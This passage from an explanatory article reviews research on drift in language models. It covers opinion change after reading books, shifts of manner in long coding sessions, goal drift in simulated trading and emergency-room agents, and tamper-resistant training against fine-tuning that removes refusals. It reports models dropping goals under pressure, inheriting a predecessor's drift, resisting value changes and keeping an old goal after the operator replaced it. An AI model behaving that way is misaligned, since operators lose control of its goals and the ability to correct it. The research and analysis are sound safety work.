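$$2p(1-p),$$

which is never more than 50%. Random variation can't explain GPT-5's 72.7%, and it could produce a rate near 54.7% only if almost every question were a coin toss for the model. But Grok 4's 27.2% after reading is what we would expect from a model that gives its usual answer about 84% of the time and learns nothing from the text.

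Geng and colleagues ran the conversations with three random seeds, but they had no control condition in which a model just answered the question again. Their significance tests for reading compare the share of changed answers with zero, but random variation alone would also produce a share above zero.

A second measure helps separate real changes from noise. The researchers asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted movement away from the model's first position as positive, so that reversals in opposite directions would not cancel out. After Grok 4 read *The Conservative Mind*, it changed sides on 47.1% of the questions and moved by 54.7 points on average, which is hard to explain by chance. After *Capital*, it changed sides on 27.5%, but the average movement was −0.1 points. Unless other answers became more extreme and offset them, many of those reversals were probably noise.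 The same pattern holds for all seven progressive texts. Models leaned progressive to begin with, so they had less room to move in that direction.

Other experiments have better controls. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five turns in one conversation with five separate conversations that ask the same question, and counts as drift only the variation beyond what the separate conversations show. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, ten times with no history and ten times after a series of other verdicts. A history in which 90% of the verdicts went one way changed the probability of a "no" by only about five percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and the effect was about twice as large on items the model was already unsure about as on the rest.

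That effect is far smaller than most in the table, but Temkit's histories contained no arguments about the item. About 7% of the replies could not be read as yes or no, and the effect almost vanishes under the least favourable assumption about those replies.

Even a clearly non-random change in a model's opinions may be justified. A model given a good argument about rent control should perhaps change its position. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for opinion drift, has a separate set of tests to distinguish revision based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure.

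Geng and colleagues tested whether a text's specific information changes a model's political answers by blanking out the sentences most similar in meaning to each question. With three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4's answers changed at a rate of 90%, both with the full texts and with the 200 most relevant sentences blanked out. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. That would be worrying, because a book's tone is not evidence about gun control. However, the rate was also 90% when Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so either part of the text seems to have been enough. The researchers also acknowledge that sentence similarity is a crude measure of relevance. A general argument for tradition might bear on many political questions without mentioning any of them.

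### Changes of manner in long sessions

Long sessions of practical work can change a model's manner even when nobody argues with it. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents. They copied the context at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

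In one example, a model that had read filler said it had no preferences among programming languages, but after a real session it chose Python. A separate model scored such replies from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant manner. In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.30 points lower than with filler. The drop often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Summarising the context did not reliably reverse the drop, but a short reminder with an example of the intended style did so for nearly all the models measured.

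The experiment measures manner and provides little evidence about values, and contexts from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect. Most users would not mind an assistant that admits to liking Python, but with some models the change in manner also came with longer replies and more violations of a required output format. The experiment also shows why a test in a fresh chat may not reflect how an agent behaves in the middle of a day's work.

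### Goals under pressure

Goals are easier to test than opinions because researchers can specify the right action in advance. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had a language model manage a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Stocks that suited one goal did not suit the other. Each simulated quarter, the agent received news and prices and could buy or sell.

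Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests according to its goal in an undisturbed run, and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run. The drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has a score of 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, where the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer suit its goal.

In one test, news reports and emails from investors argued against the goal but never instructed the agent to change it. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it concerned emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other one removed most of the drift.

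The agents had more trouble changing course. Arike and colleagues told them to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end, and then to return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse most agents did in the second. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made an off-goal investment in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action.

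To find the cause of the drift, the researchers first replaced the profit phase with one long, meaningless message. Drift fell sharply for most models, so the distance between the instruction and the decision explains little of it. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose again, and rose further with more of these replies. They take this as a sign that agents copy patterns in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings has also stopped doing its job, which is a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal.

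### Drift that one agent takes over from another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Under direct pressure for 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over the same fund for ten more steps under continued pressure. GPT-4o mini's messages appeared in the newer model's context as if the newer model had written them.

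The table shows how several models behaved in this test and two others. In one of the other tests, a user contradicted the goal in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In the other, the operator edited the system prompt to replace the goal after 15 steps, while the record of the agent's earlier actions stayed in the context.

| Model | Takes over from a drifting agent | A user contradicts the system prompt | The operator replaces the goal |
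|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the goal | Follow the system prompt in every run | Switch |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Mostly follows the user | Switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Recognises the goal but struggles to pursue it | Mostly follows the user | Switches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Recognises the goal but struggles to pursue it | Follows the system prompt more often than without reasoning | Switches |
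| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Mostly follows the system prompt | Keeps the old goal |

How well a model obeyed the system prompt over a user did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at obeying the system prompt but among the worst at resisting drift. GPT-5.1 was the only model that stayed reliable across all the trading tests. In tests where GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step temporary phase and failed to return properly to its main goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps.

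Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while staff urged it to treat the sickest first. Most models returned to the assigned priority after taking over from GPT-4o mini, so the trading results don't apply everywhere. The researchers think the simpler task may have helped, because the agent only had to sort a queue. Treating the sickest patients first counts as drift in this test, although many people would prefer it.

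The evidence has other limits. The first takeover test used a single run by GPT-4o mini, and the trading experiments generally had ten random seeds. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Temkit included a few slightly newer ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but tested judgements instead of goals. Models released since mid-2026 may be much better at ignoring a bad history, or may face much longer histories than those tested.

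### Why a bad history invites imitation

In-context adaptation gives a simple reason to expect a model to inherit drift from a previous agent. In the earlier example of careful and careless assistants, one leaked address raised the predicted probability of another leak to 36.5%, and a second leak would raise it to 49.6%. If a model acts on such predictions, two bad decisions by a previous agent can outweigh a clear instruction.

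The calculation does not depend on who made the decisions, unless the model has learned that a new agent has taken over. It also suggests that good histories should help. Arike and colleagues found some sign of this, since GPT-4o mini drifted less when continuing from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than from its own, though most such differences were not statistically significant. The effect levels off in the example because the prediction cannot exceed 50%, which is compatible with Temkit's finding that five earlier verdicts matter as much as fifty.

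There are possible explanations other than imitation. Some agents may have misunderstood the task. After a takeover, GPT-5-mini pursued its goal only imperfectly until the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. Several models invested new money correctly but left the old holdings alone, which looks more like an incomplete correction of the portfolio than a new goal. The agents also kept receiving messages that argued against the goal, including praise for drifting, which may have contributed. An agent might also reasonably assume that its predecessor had a good reason for its choices.

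An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the agent the same unsuitable stocks without the record of how they were bought. The problem would come from the record if the agent then sold them promptly, and from the task or the instructions if it kept them.

An operator can remove a bad history by restarting the agent with an empty context, unless the agent needs that history for its work. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring what agents pass to one another and testing them in long simulations before deployment.

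### When later training changes conduct

Clearing the context does not undo a change to the weights. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model could weaken its refusals even when the new training data were harmless. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it misbehave on subjects far from that task, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

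Both effects can arise because the new data fit more than one rule. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on 1,000 examples of helpful answers to ordinary requests. None of the requests is dangerous, so the examples fit "help with every request" and "help with every request except dangerous ones" equally well. The training loss does not favour the second rule, so the old refusals survive only if the updates happen to leave them intact. Similarly, examples of bad conduct on one narrow task may fit both "behave badly here" and "behave badly in general".

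The damage could spread through shared features, as in the calculation for OML. If ordinary and dangerous requests share many features, training on ordinary requests may also change how the model responds to dangerous ones.

A test of retained knowledge can miss the loss of a refusal. After adaptation, a model could retain all its knowledge of a dangerous subject but become more willing to explain it, and it would still get a perfect score on the test.

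Losing refusals matters most in open-weight models, because anyone can download and train them further, and the original developer can't supervise those updates or withdraw the copies. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of how the model behaves after someone tampers with it. The only exception it identifies is gpt-oss, for which OpenAI reported the results of deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

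### Training a safeguard to survive

Tamper-resistant training applies meta-learning to this problem. The inner loop simulates what someone might later do to the weights, and the outer loop changes the original weights so that the safeguard still works afterwards. In the notation for adaptation, a general version of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[L_{\text{safe}}\big(U(\theta, D)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

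Here $D$ is the data for a simulated round of fine-tuning, $U(\theta, D)$ is the resulting model, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ measures how badly that model violates the safeguard. The second term keeps the original model useful. Without it, training could reduce $L_{\text{safe}}$ by leaving the model unable to do anything.

MAML trains weights from which a few gradient steps achieve a lot. Tamper-resistant training uses the same structure to make steps against the safeguard achieve as little as possible, while keeping the model good at everything else. Its objective therefore covers behaviour outside the adapted task, which MAML's objective omits.

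A model with one weight shows what such training can achieve. Let the safeguard work fully at $\theta = 0$ and fail completely at $\theta = 1$, and let the later training have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a(\theta-1)^2$. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the weight after $k$ steps is

$$\theta_k = 1 - (1 - 0.1a)^k.$$

Suppose the outer loop can reduce the steepness $a$ from 1 to 0.1, for instance by changing other weights in the network.

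| Later training steps | Weight without protection ($a = 1$) | Weight with protection ($a = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.395 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

If the inner loop simulates five gradient steps, the protection looks almost complete, but after 500 steps it has nearly disappeared. The statistical consistency of gradient descent, an advantage for MAML, works against the safeguard here. Such protection delays tampering, which may still be worthwhile if it makes tampering expensive.

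In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tamper-resistant training for open-weight language models and reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and one other, and warned that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

Evaluation is still a problem. *TamperBench* (2026) describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. It offers a common set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that rigorous evaluation has to consider every available kind of tampering.

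The objective above also minimises an average, whereas someone who wants to remove a safeguard can choose the attack that works best. A model that withstands eight of nine attacks does well on average but is still vulnerable to anyone who tries the ninth. An outer loop could minimise the worst result instead, but only among the attacks its designers thought to simulate.

### The case against resistance

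Whether stability is desirable depends on which goals it preserves. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also lack corrigibility, meaning they may not accept correction from the people responsible for them. They add that a tendency to drift currently limits the harm from deceptive agents, because an agent that can't keep a goal can't pursue a hidden one for long. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to.

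On this view, making a model's values permanent would be risky before anyone can check that they are right. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to refuse all questions about medication doses, and later learns that nurses need the answers. In the one-weight example, the protection raises the number of steps needed to remove the refusal from 5 to about 50. It slows the developer's correction just as much, because gradient descent works the same way regardless of who runs it or why.

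The opposing argument is that drift is a poor way to correct mistakes. An agent that loses its goal under pressure doesn't necessarily acquire a better one. Its new goal may come from a hostile message, a careless predecessor or the tone of a long book. Developers also can't know which goal a drifting model will have when they need to correct it. If the original values were mostly right, accidental changes are more likely to make them worse than better.

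Which of the two arguments is stronger depends on who controls later training. A company that keeps its model's weights private can prevent unauthorised training without making the weights hard to change. A developer that releases open weights can't correct downloaded copies anyway, so it loses little by making them hard to change, though this hinders users with legitimate reasons to change the protected behaviour.

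A system can be both stable and obedient if its commitments include accepting authorised changes. For example, an assistant told to protect customers' addresses should ignore a stranger who claims to have permission, but obey the operator who withdraws the instruction. An assistant that ignores both people would get full marks on a test of stability alone, as would one that obeys both on a test of obedience alone.

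The trading experiments come close to testing stability and correctability together. Qwen3-235B kept its old goal after the operator replaced it, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when run without reasoning. Both would have passed a test of stability alone. GPT-5.1 resisted the investors' messages and GPT-4o mini's bad example, but switched as soon as the operator changed the goal. So one model was both stable and correctable, at least for goals set in a prompt. There is no comparable result here for values trained into the weights, where authorised updates and attacks both arrive as gradient steps.
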